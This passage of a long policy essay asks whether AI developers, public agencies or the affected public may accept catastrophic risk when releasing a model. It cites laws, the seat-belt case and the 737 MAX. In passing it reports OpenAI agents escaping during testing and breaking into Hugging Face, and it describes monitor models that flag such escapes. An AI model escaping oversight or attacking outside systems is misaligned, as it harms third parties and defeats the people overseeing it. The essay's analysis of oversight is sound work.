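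thezvi, who quotes these terms, welcomes the assessments but denies that they fulfil Altman's promise. He points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. For deciding whether a company may accept risks on other people's behalf, that omission is more serious than the missing Slack access. Transluce and OpenAI do intend a second assessment in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

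Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, objecting that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessment teams. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

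#### The White House Accord

OpenAI says the assessments also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed this one-page document on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

The companies promise to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The National Law Review notes that it creates no legal duty, imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. It also establishes no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's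 *US AI accord*.

The auditor's task is also narrow. In the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". A developer's controls could pass that audit and still leave a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, because the auditor does not judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The signatories leave that judgement with the developer, saying that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They add that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

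Under all these arrangements, outsiders can improve a finding and embarrass a company that ignores them. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

### Knowing a risk and having the right to impose it

Estlund's objection that being right doesn't make someone the boss would still apply even if the accountability were much better and everyone agreed that the developer had estimated the risk correctly. An engineer may know better than anyone that a new dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, but that doesn't entitle her to fill the reservoir above a town.

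A defender of the developer can reply that a rule against imposing any risk on others would forbid most of ordinary life. Everyone who drives a car, for example, imposes a small risk on strangers without asking them. We require drivers to take reasonable care and to compensate the people they injure, and the defender can ask why developers should have to do more.

Liability works well when accidents are frequent and small enough that the company can pay for them as they happen. It does much less to justify a risk that will probably cost the company nothing but might cost it more than it owns. Suppose courts awarded $10 million for each death. A catastrophe that killed 10,000 people would cost the developer $100 billion, which is more than many companies could pay, and the people killed could not be compensated. That liability would also be a weaker deterrent than its size suggests, because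 at 1 chance in 10,000 a year the expected cost is only $10 million a year, which a company with billions in revenue could easily treat as a business expense. Insurance could cover part of what the developer could not pay, but if the developer chooses how much insurance to buy, it is still deciding how much protection strangers get.

The competition argument is a better reply. Someone has to decide about model B, and if no public body has the power to do so, a refusal by the developer is also a decision that affects strangers. On this view the developer holds the power temporarily, much as a passer-by may direct traffic after an accident until the police arrive. I think this is the most defensible version of the case, but it gives the developer less authority than the argument from liberty did. The passer-by has to hand over when the police come and may not block their way. A developer that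 relied on this argument could not consistently oppose every attempt to set up a public authority.

The argument is also weaker when every developer uses it. Each of five developers can say, perhaps truthfully, that its own release adds little to a risk the others have already created, but the public bears the combined risk of all five. Anthropic recognises this problem and estimates absolute risk separately, but a company still controls only its own share of the industry's total risk.

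#### The conflict of interest

The developer profits if it judges the risk acceptable. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to football, where nobody calls their own fouls. They cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, while it was also preparing to list its shares. A company with commitments that large needs products to sell.

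Developers can point to decisions that went against their commercial interest. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security. Those decisions cost money, so the profit motive doesn't settle everything. However, the company that imposed a pause also decides when to lift it. Outsiders can also see the cases where a company chose caution more easily than those where it overruled a worried employee.

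#### Doubts inside the companies

Some of the people in charge doubt that the present arrangement is good enough. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 and serves on the committee that oversees safety decisions. A day after joining, he said that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He had joined because he thought OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk, and he asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". In November, Altman said it would be "very bad" if companies and the world treated the next four years of AI as they had the last four, and he called for shared safety standards.

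Someone could hold these doubts about how well companies handle risk and still believe that companies should decide. OpenAI came closer to addressing whether companies have the right to decide when it discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The company wrote that whether and how to proceed must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI didn't say the same of ordinary releases, and it could reasonably argue that they are less dangerous. But it has acknowledged that some risks are too important for a company to accept alone. Where those risks begin is still disputed, and for now each developer decides that for itself.

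### When the developer built the reviewer

If model A supplies the finding for model B, the developer's formal position does not change. The company still releases B and is still the one people can sue. But the argument from knowledge changes, because it assumes that the developer's staff understand B. If they take the figure of 1 in 10,000 from A and cannot reconstruct how A produced it, they know only what is in A's report, which an agency with access to A and the same evidence could also know.

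A reviewer AI can notice things that people miss. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. The company later built a monitoring system in which reviewer models examine what other models think and do, and AI investigators decide whether a case needs human attention. OpenAI then replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the system. It raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was an easy test because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it designed the system. The system flagged the September escape, a more realistic test, within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing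 the alert three minutes later.

Model A doesn't remove the conflict of interest, though. A has no shares in the company, but the developer chooses A's training, its instructions and the evidence it is given, and can also choose which version of A to rely on. Suppose each version has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving an unsafe method, and the developer tries five versions whose errors are independent. The chance that at least one wrongly approves is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. This could happen without anyone cheating, because engineers might "fix" the reviewer whenever it raises what they consider a false alarm and leave it alone once it approves.

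Outside assessors could look for this, but they may depend on AI too. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and far more material than they could read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. To check A's approval of B, assessors would need every verdict A gave, including those the developer discarded, a record of how A changed between verdicts, and enough time for people to read the important parts themselves.

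## The view that only a public authority may accept the risk

Some political philosophers think a developer would not be entitled to accept the risk however much outside checks improved. In their view, a private company is the wrong kind of body to decide how much danger everyone else must live with, even if it decides well.

### Private judgement and public standing

In *The Privatized State*, the political philosopher Chiara Cordelli argues that a government cannot rule legitimately once it has handed its functions to private bodies. Her cases include prisons, schools and health care. Contractors in these fields do more than carry out orders. A prison officer, for example, acts partly as a judge. In her slides *Privatization, Representation, and Accountability*, she asks whether legitimacy limits privatization even where privatization would improve results.

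Her argument comes from Immanuel Kant, who imagined people living without a state. They have rights but no common judge, so each must decide where their own rights end and a neighbour's begin. Even a wise person who does this imposes a private opinion on someone with an equal claim to judge. Kant's solution is a public institution that decides in everyone's name. Cordelli thinks outsourcing takes people back towards life without a state, because their duties and freedoms then depend on the "merely unilateral will of private actors". Maffettone quotes this phrase from her book in an essay also called *The Privatized State*. According to the review *Democracy Is the Answer to Privatization* (2023), she holds that no gain in efficiency or equality can make up for the missing legitimacy.

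If she is right, an agency should decide whether to accept the risk of model B, even if the developer would estimate that risk more accurately.

Cordelli's argument must be adapted before it applies to AI, because it concerns tasks that a government had and gave away, and no government ever gave developers the task of accepting catastrophic risks. A defender of the developer can say that releasing software is ordinary private business, like opening a bakery. But a bakery changes little for people who never shop there, while the release of model B determines how much danger of sudden death strangers must live with. Releasing it looks much more like drawing the boundary between one person's freedom and another's safety, which Kant thinks nobody may do alone. The comparison with driving helps the developer less than it seems to, because public bodies set the speed limits and licensing rules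 under which drivers impose risks on strangers.

Philip Pettit reaches a similar conclusion from a different idea of freedom. Pettit, who revived an older republican tradition, holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, whereas on a common view they are unfree only when someone does interfere. His standard example is a slave with a kind master, who may live comfortably for years, but only as long as the master remains kind. Pettit calls this condition domination. Because a gentler master would still have the power to interfere, his remedy is to bring that power under the control of the people subject to it.

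On this account, a good record does not entitle a developer to accept the risk on the public's behalf. When OpenAI halted training for 11 days in September, the public benefited from a decision it had no power to demand or prolong. A developer's position does differ from that of a slave's master, since the developer has no power over any particular person and doesn't want to hurt anyone. But people exposed to model B still have to hope that the company's good intentions last, and Pettit objects to people being put in that position.

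Pettit's argument applies to governments too. An agency that could expose people to danger without answering to anyone would dominate them just as a company would. The case for giving the decision to an agency therefore depends on the controls placed on that agency.

### What an agency has that a company lacks

An agency can act only within the powers that a legislature has given it, whereas a company needs no such grant to release a model. The US car safety statute of 1966, for instance, directs the Secretary of Transportation to issue standards that are practicable, meet the need for safety and use objective terms. Bolinder (2026) argues that before courts look at an agency's reasons, they must identify the grant of authority, establish how far it extends and decide whether the agency stayed within it.

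When an American agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal and invite public comment. A critic of model B could then put a neglected danger on the record, and the agency would have to respond to any serious point. The agency must also give its reasons, and people harmed by the decision can ask a court to review those reasons.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, have compared AI safety to car safety. They wrote that better roads, seat belts and traffic laws made cars safe enough for wide use without stopping people from driving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A public agency did much of that work, and the leading American case on an agency's duty to give reasons for its decisions concerns seat belts.

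### How a court tests reasons

In 1977 the US government required carmakers to fit restraints that protect occupants automatically. Manufacturers could choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car safety regulator, estimated that such devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and assumed that 60 per cent of new cars would have airbags. By 1981, however, manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of cars, and owners could easily detach most of these belts and leave them detached. NHTSA decided that it could no longer predict much benefit from the requirement, which would cost about $1 billion, and withdrew it. The insurer State Farm challenged the withdrawal in court.

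In 1983 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the withdrawal was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without adequate reasoning behind it. Judges may not substitute their own judgement for the agency's, the Court said, but the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency normally fails this test if it does any of the following:

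- relies on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider;
- entirely ignores an important aspect of the problem;
- gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence;
- reaches a conclusion too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of opinion.

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA was wrong not to consider requiring airbags. The agency still thought airbags were effective, so requiring them was the obvious response if detachable belts were useless. Yet its statement did not discuss that option. Lawyers defending the withdrawal cited practical difficulties, such as fitting airbags in small cars, but the justices refused to consider these because NHTSA had not given them as reasons when it made its decision.

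The justices split five to four over the belts. The majority accepted that an agency may act when the evidence is uncertain, but held that it can't justify its decision merely by announcing "substantial uncertainty." In surveys, drivers with automatic belts had used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA could reasonably doubt that those drivers were typical, but it had overlooked inertia. Once reattached, an automatic belt protects its user on every trip until someone detaches it again, whereas a manual belt protects only people who remember to fasten it each time. The Court did not rule that the belts would work, and sent the matter back to the agency to reconsider.

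Suppose an agency licensed model B and explained only that model A had reported a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. A court applying this test would ask how the agency had dealt with evidence against that figure, and whether it had considered a smaller release or tighter limits on what B could do, which are the counterparts of the airbag option. If the agency had ignored these, its lawyers could not save the licence by producing a better analysis in court. A chief executive could release B for the same reason without a comparable duty to explain the decision.

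In judicial review, judges test the agency's reasoning but defer to the agency on technical questions. They could therefore uphold a licence that was carefully argued but based on a wrong number.

### What the law requires in late 2026

None of the main laws and bills on the most capable AI models would make a developer get a public body's approval before deployment.

| Law or bill | Public approval before deployment? | What it relies on instead |
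|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Risk assessment and reporting; the European Commission can later demand changes or withdrawal, and impose fines |
| California SB 53 | No | Disclosure, incident reports and later penalties |
| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | No | Voluntary certification by private bodies, which would help a developer defend itself in court |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Disclosure, incident reports, a yearly outside audit from 2028 and later penalties |
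| New York RAISE Act | No | Disclosure, incident reports and later penalties |

The EU AI Act goes furthest. Developers of the largest general-purpose models must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents, but they don't have to wait for permission to release a model. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and call on the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer's acceptance of the risk therefore stands unless the Commission notices a problem, which it may not do in time.

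Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls SB 53 the first American law to regulate frontier developers. The year before, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety and testing duties on them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish a report by the time they deploy a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, would instead have had California's attorney general choose private organisations to certify models, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits.

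New York's legislature came closer to a legal limit on the risk a developer may accept. The RAISE Act it passed in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, although the developer would have been the first to judge what was unreasonable. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

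Illinois added the audit requirement in July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that large developers must hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) notes that the duty applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that California and New York have no equivalent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so even the higher penalty is at most 0.6 per cent of a covered developer's annual revenue. Like the auditor under the White House Accord, the Illinois auditor does not judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

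According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), these state laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will operate the same models everywhere.

A developer could argue that these laws already give it public authorization, because legislatures considered stricter rules, chose disclosure and so left companies to accept the risk. This argument has some merit, since a legislature can decide that an activity needs no licence. But the laws neither specify how much risk developers may impose nor give them the power to decide. In the seat belt case, the Supreme Court warned against treating Congress's failure to act as approval. The legal question was different, but the difficulty is similar, since lawmakers may leave something alone because they approve of it, because they can't agree, or because they haven't got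 round to it.

### Suing after the event

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents, using older law that applies to businesses in general. The state claims that OpenAI broke its unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

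Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company spokesman replied that the state was singling OpenAI out over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

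The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that the 80 or so incidents in the complaint are cases OpenAI itself reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. If a court counted each incident as one violation, the penalty would be only about $200,000 for each of the two OpenAI entities the state has named. A court might count many more violations, and an order to change how the company tests its models could cost far more than the fines. No court has yet ruled on any of the claims.

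The nuisance claim would bring a public body, the court, close to deciding whether the risk is acceptable. California argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. A licensing agency would weigh the two in advance, but a judge would be doing so months after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. If model B caused a catastrophe, the same process would start only after at least 10,000 people had died.

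OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a licence required only for public release would not have covered the risk. An agency would also need authority over development and internal use.

### What the aviation regulator approved

Aviation requires the prior government approval that AI lacks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an American aircraft design before US airlines can use it, and it certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

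The FAA delegated most of the underlying findings to Boeing. Congress allows this, and the FAA has done it for more than 50 years because its staff is limited and a manufacturer's engineers know the product well. Selected Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, check on the FAA's behalf that a design meets FAA rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and that by November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91 (87 per cent).

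The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a faulty reading caused MCAS to push the nose down more than 20 times before the pilots lost control. The same kind of fault caused the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 the following March.

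People at Boeing had known about the danger for years. In 2012 a company test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might lead to more certification work and pilot training, and an authorized representative agreed.

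In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours the FAA granted the company's request to remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The officials who granted the request did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash.

An audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general supports the central point of the committee's report, which Democratic staff wrote in severe language. The auditors found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not completely understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the arrangements at Boeing did not make the delegated staff independent enough. The right public body had followed the proper procedure under a statute, but it did not have a sound understanding of what it was approving.

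Delegation doesn't always end this way. Between 2010 and 2018, when manufacturers did much of their own certification work, American airlines had one passenger death. The committee thinks this record made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

#### The reforms of 2020

Congress changed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation and the overall structure (Flying, 2021). The FAA must now approve the manufacturers' delegated employees directly and appoint safety advisers to communicate with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*. The law also forbids employers to put undue pressure on these employees, according to *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021). It repealed 2018 instructions for the FAA to make full use of delegation.

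Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* reports that the FAA may no longer delegate certification of a "novel or unusual design feature" in critical components. This is the most relevant change for AI. Alignment methods have no long record of service, so a similar rule would cover a large part of any AI safety case. The agency would itself have to check the method used on model B, or refuse the licence.

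Model A's finding might be harder to check than MCAS was. FAA engineers could have understood the simulator result if someone had shown it to them, so better disclosure would have helped a lot. But an agency could have model A's complete records, including every verdict the developer discarded, and still be unable to tell whether the 1 in 10,000 figure was right. If the agency licensed B anyway, it would be formally accepting the risk based on a finding it could neither reproduce nor test, and the developer, which built A, would have shaped that decision.

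### Capture, expertise and politics

Critics of regulation would say that the MAX shows how agencies usually come to serve the industries they oversee. The House committee describes the FAA's failure as regulatory capture. It found that managers had overruled the agency's technical experts in Boeing's favour, and that 56 per cent of staff in the aircraft certification service thought the agency was under too much outside influence. A single agency that licensed the handful of companies building frontier AI would probably face similar pressure.

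Defenders of this view can reply that a captured agency fails by its own standards, and outsiders can hold it to them. Congress could demand records from the FAA and Boeing, and the committee obtained about 600,000 pages before lawmakers changed the statute. A company that puts its commercial interests first violates no public mandate, because it has none. This is a good reason to prefer a flawed agency to no agency, but the reforms came after 346 deaths, and some of the work took years more. An expert panel that the 2020 law required did not submit its 53 recommendations until September 2024, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*. For a risk like model B's, an agency would have to resist capture before the first disaster.

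The objection that agencies lack expertise is harder to answer, because an agency that depends on the developer for its findings may repeat them. A legislature can pay for better staff and give them access to models, and the agency can place the burden of proof on the developer. The agency can notice that the evidence for model B is too weak without knowing how to build B. The power to refuse is therefore useful even to an agency that knows less than the company, though much less so if officials feel obliged to approve a model whenever they can't disprove the developer's claims.

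More expertise also creates a difficulty for Cordelli, since it leaves more of the decision to unelected officials. The review *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice* argues that policymaking by officials faces a legitimacy challenge similar to the one she raises against private bodies. Cordelli accepts that officials exercise real discretion, but holds that they can do so legitimately within the right institutions, with oversight by elected representatives and a say for citizens. The Supreme Court expressed the same worry in the seat belt case, quoting an earlier warning that without strict demands on agencies, expertise can become "a monster which rules with no practical limits on its discretion".

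Politics can distort a public decision for reasons that have little to do with safety. The restraint requirement went through about 60 rulemaking notices as successive governments imposed, suspended and revived it. Congress had already banned one alternative, a device that stopped a car from starting until people fastened their belts, because drivers hated it. Governments may also want an industry's money. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment helped California turn a budget deficit into a surplus, and that about half of the year's venture funding in the state was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. California still sued OpenAI, but an agency deciding whether to license the company's next model would know that a refusal might reduce the state's revenue.

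Some of this pressure is democratic. In the seat belt case, as Pierce (2026) recounts, Justice William Rehnquist wrote in a partial dissent for four justices that a new administration could reasonably reassess a rule's costs and benefits because voters had chosen that administration. The majority still required reasons that the evidence could support, though it did not deny that policy may change after an election. Both positions assume that the people at risk can vote in the election, but only eight of the 157 people on the Ethiopian Airlines flight were US citizens.

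## The view that the affected public must consent first

One response to the Ethiopian Airlines crash is that the FAA should answer to foreign passengers as well as to Americans. A more radical response is that no company or agency may expose people to a catastrophic risk without their prior consent. On this view, the developer of model B needs the consent of about eight billion people, just as a surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that would clearly help the patient.

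### Consent, exchange and justification

Requiring everyone's consent to every risk would forbid driving and much else in ordinary life. In a large group, unanimity is almost impossible even when nearly everyone is willing. If each of 10,000 people is 99.9 per cent likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all agree is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000. A veto can also do harm, since one person who blocked a vaccination programme would leave everyone else exposed to the disease without their consent.

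Philosophers have therefore looked for a weaker condition that still protects the individual. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. He argues that this right can be overridden if the risk belongs to an equitable practice of risk-taking from which the person also gains. A large benefit to other people would not be enough. Drivers endanger pedestrians, for example, but most pedestrians also travel by road and eat food that arrives by lorry.

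Contractualists hold that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects. They compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them together. Johann Frick applies this idea to risk in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). He imagines a million children who will all die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of complete protection, but otherwise do nothing. If all the children received the second vaccine, about 1,000 would die. Frick thinks we may still choose it, because it offers each child the better prospect before anyone knows who will be unlucky.

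### When the harm could fall on everyone

Suppose the second vaccine works either for all the children or for none. Each child still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is still 1,000, so no child has a stronger objection than before. But there is now a 1 in 1,000 chance that all million children die. Under a theory based only on each person's prospects, the two situations are equivalent.

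Model B makes the difficulty worse. If a catastrophe with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year killed exactly 10,000 people, chosen at random from eight billion, each person's annual risk of dying in it would be 1 in 8 billion. Almost any benefit would outweigh an objection to so small a risk. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's annual risk would be 1 in 10,000. Each person would then have a serious objection, but cures for common diseases could still outweigh it. Many people would still think it wrong to risk the whole human population on those terms.

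Frick can explain that reaction, but his explanation goes beyond individual objections. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has value in itself, which gives people a reason to prevent extinction even though people who never exist cannot complain. This argument helps much less with an event that kills 10,000 people and leaves humanity intact.

Hansson's fair exchange has a different problem. Road users impose similar risks on one another, while people who have never heard of model B impose no comparable risk on its developer. They may gain from cheaper medicine or faster research, but someone has to show that the gains reach them. The survivors of a road accident can also compensate the victims and improve the road, but a disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to pay compensation or learn from the mistake.

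Someone must still decide under either theory, because people will disagree about whether an exchange is fair or a justification good enough. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the public should make that decision. They write, about research on human extinction, that "choosing which risks to take must be a democratic endeavour". They want deliberative assemblies to consider the field's policy recommendations, and then a wider group of ordinary citizens, who will bear the risk, to approve them. This replaces each person's consent with collective consent, so a minority can still be exposed to a danger it voted against.

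Cremer and Kemp also expect democracy to limit risk-taking, since voters are unlikely to tolerate a catastrophe that could kill many of them. They cite low public support for using nuclear weapons. Democracy might limit the risk less for model B, because a voter facing a 1 in 8 billion chance of death has little selfish reason to object.

### Who counts as affected

Holding a vote requires deciding who can vote. The all-affected principle says that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin points out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this is circular, because who is affected depends on which option wins, and which option wins depends on who votes. Avoiding this circularity requires including everyone whom any available option might affect. Goodin concludes that, in principle, almost everybody in the world should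 have a vote on almost everything.

The all-affected principle, which gives a vote to everyone a decision could affect, is more plausible for deploying model B than for a local parking rule. If B could kill people anywhere, everyone has a similar stake, so there is little need to argue about how much say to give people with small stakes. The principle sounds absurd for most decisions, and critics prefer to give the vote to people who must obey the resulting law. That alternative excludes most of the people B could kill, because a licence from an American agency places no legal duty on someone in Nairobi.

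A global vote on each new model is still impractical. Goodin recognises the practical limits and considers substitutes, such as making a country compensate the outsiders it harms. Like Hansson's exchange, compensation cannot help people who have been killed.

Future people cannot vote on whether to release B, though a catastrophe could leave them a much poorer world and a refusal to release it could deprive them of cures. People alive today can appoint someone to speak for future people, as Wales has done with its commissioner for future generations, but a representative can only guess what they would accept. Requiring the actual consent of every affected person would therefore rule out both releasing B and refusing to release it.

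### "Strong public buy-in"

The best-known demand for public agreement is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute launched it on 22 October 2025, with signatories including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would stay until two conditions hold:

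- "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably"
- "strong public buy-in"

The public could therefore keep the ban in place even if scientists agreed that a system was safe. The condition also applies to development, so a company couldn't build the system first and ask afterwards. But the Statement does not define "strong", specify which public it means or explain how to measure that public's support. It also might not cover Model B, since a system can be capable of killing 10,000 people without being superintelligent.

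Signatories put different weight on the second condition. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who describes the Statement as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". On that reading, an agency could judge whether the measures are adequate. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complains that developers have not been "asking humanity if this is OK", which is much closer to a demand for consent.

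The institute's own poll shows that the second condition could be hard to meet. Hardin reports that 64 per cent of Americans think superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The full poll results, published in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that this group includes the 30 per cent who think nobody should ever develop it. Even if scientific agreement persuaded everyone else, that 30 per cent would remain opposed. The Statement does not define "strong" buy-in, so it is unclear whether 70 per cent would be enough.

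thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes the main objections. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that a worldwide ban would need a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, and that people would be less willing to sign if the text spelled this out. Sriram Krishnan, who was advising the White House on AI, called it a "Stop AI" letter. In reply, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, pointed out that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". thezvi, who signed, thinks the Statement's purpose is to make opposition visible, with detailed policy to follow. That is a fair defence of a petition. A public that wants to give or withhold consent still needs a procedure for doing so.

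### How much power a public process has

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a scale for such procedures. Their Democracy Levels measure how much of a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process, typically a group of people selected by lot who study a question and deliberate. The main worked example concerns rules on persuasion by AI. Applied to the release of model B, the levels would look like this:

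| Level | Who decides whether to release B |
|---|---|
| L0 | The developer alone |
| L1 | The developer, after hearing an assembly's advice |
| L2 | An assembly, unless the developer vetoes or amends its decision by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | An assembly, whose decision binds the developer, if the developer chooses to call one |
| L4 | An assembly with binding power, which any planned release triggers automatically |
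| L5 | Democratic bodies, which also control when and how such assemblies take place |

L1, L2 and L3 correspond to the advisory, default and final weights that an AI verdict can have. Ovadya and colleagues suggest that a company might put release decisions at L2 and the rules for a model's behaviour at L4. Someone who believes in prior consent couldn't accept L2 for model B, because the developer could still overrule a refusal. L3 wouldn't be enough either, because a developer that expected a refusal could choose not to ask, so prior consent requires at least L4.

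A high level does not guarantee a good process. Ovadya and colleagues separately assess the quality of the process, public trust, and the organisation's ability to bind itself. Quality includes whether members represent the population and understand the issue. Meta's Oversight Board reaches L4 for its rulings on individual posts, although Meta did not design it to be representative. Meta's Community Forums aim to be representative but rank at L1 because they only inform the company.

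Sampling error also limits what an assembly can show. With 100 members chosen at random, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so a vote of 55 to 45 for releasing B would be weak evidence that most of the population would agree after the same deliberation. The billions of people who were not selected would have consented only in the sense that people like them did.

Ovadya and colleagues see a stronger case for a democratic process when a decision affects third parties who cannot reasonably opt out and the effects are large enough to justify the cost of the process. They do not say that every decision needs one. Model B meets all the conditions, and they list safety thresholds for releasing more capable models among the decisions that may qualify. They respond to the objection that governments should simply regulate by pointing out that regulators act slowly, can be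 undemocratic themselves, and have no jurisdiction over much of a global technology. A company that sets up its own process avoids some of these problems, but at the lower levels it also chooses what question to ask.

### What the alignment assemblies decided

Developers have tried asking the public on a small scale. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran a series of consultations, which it describes in *Alignment Assemblies*. It says that only a few people decide when to release models and "what constitutes appropriate risk", although these decisions affect everyone. None of its five main questions that year asked participants to make either decision.

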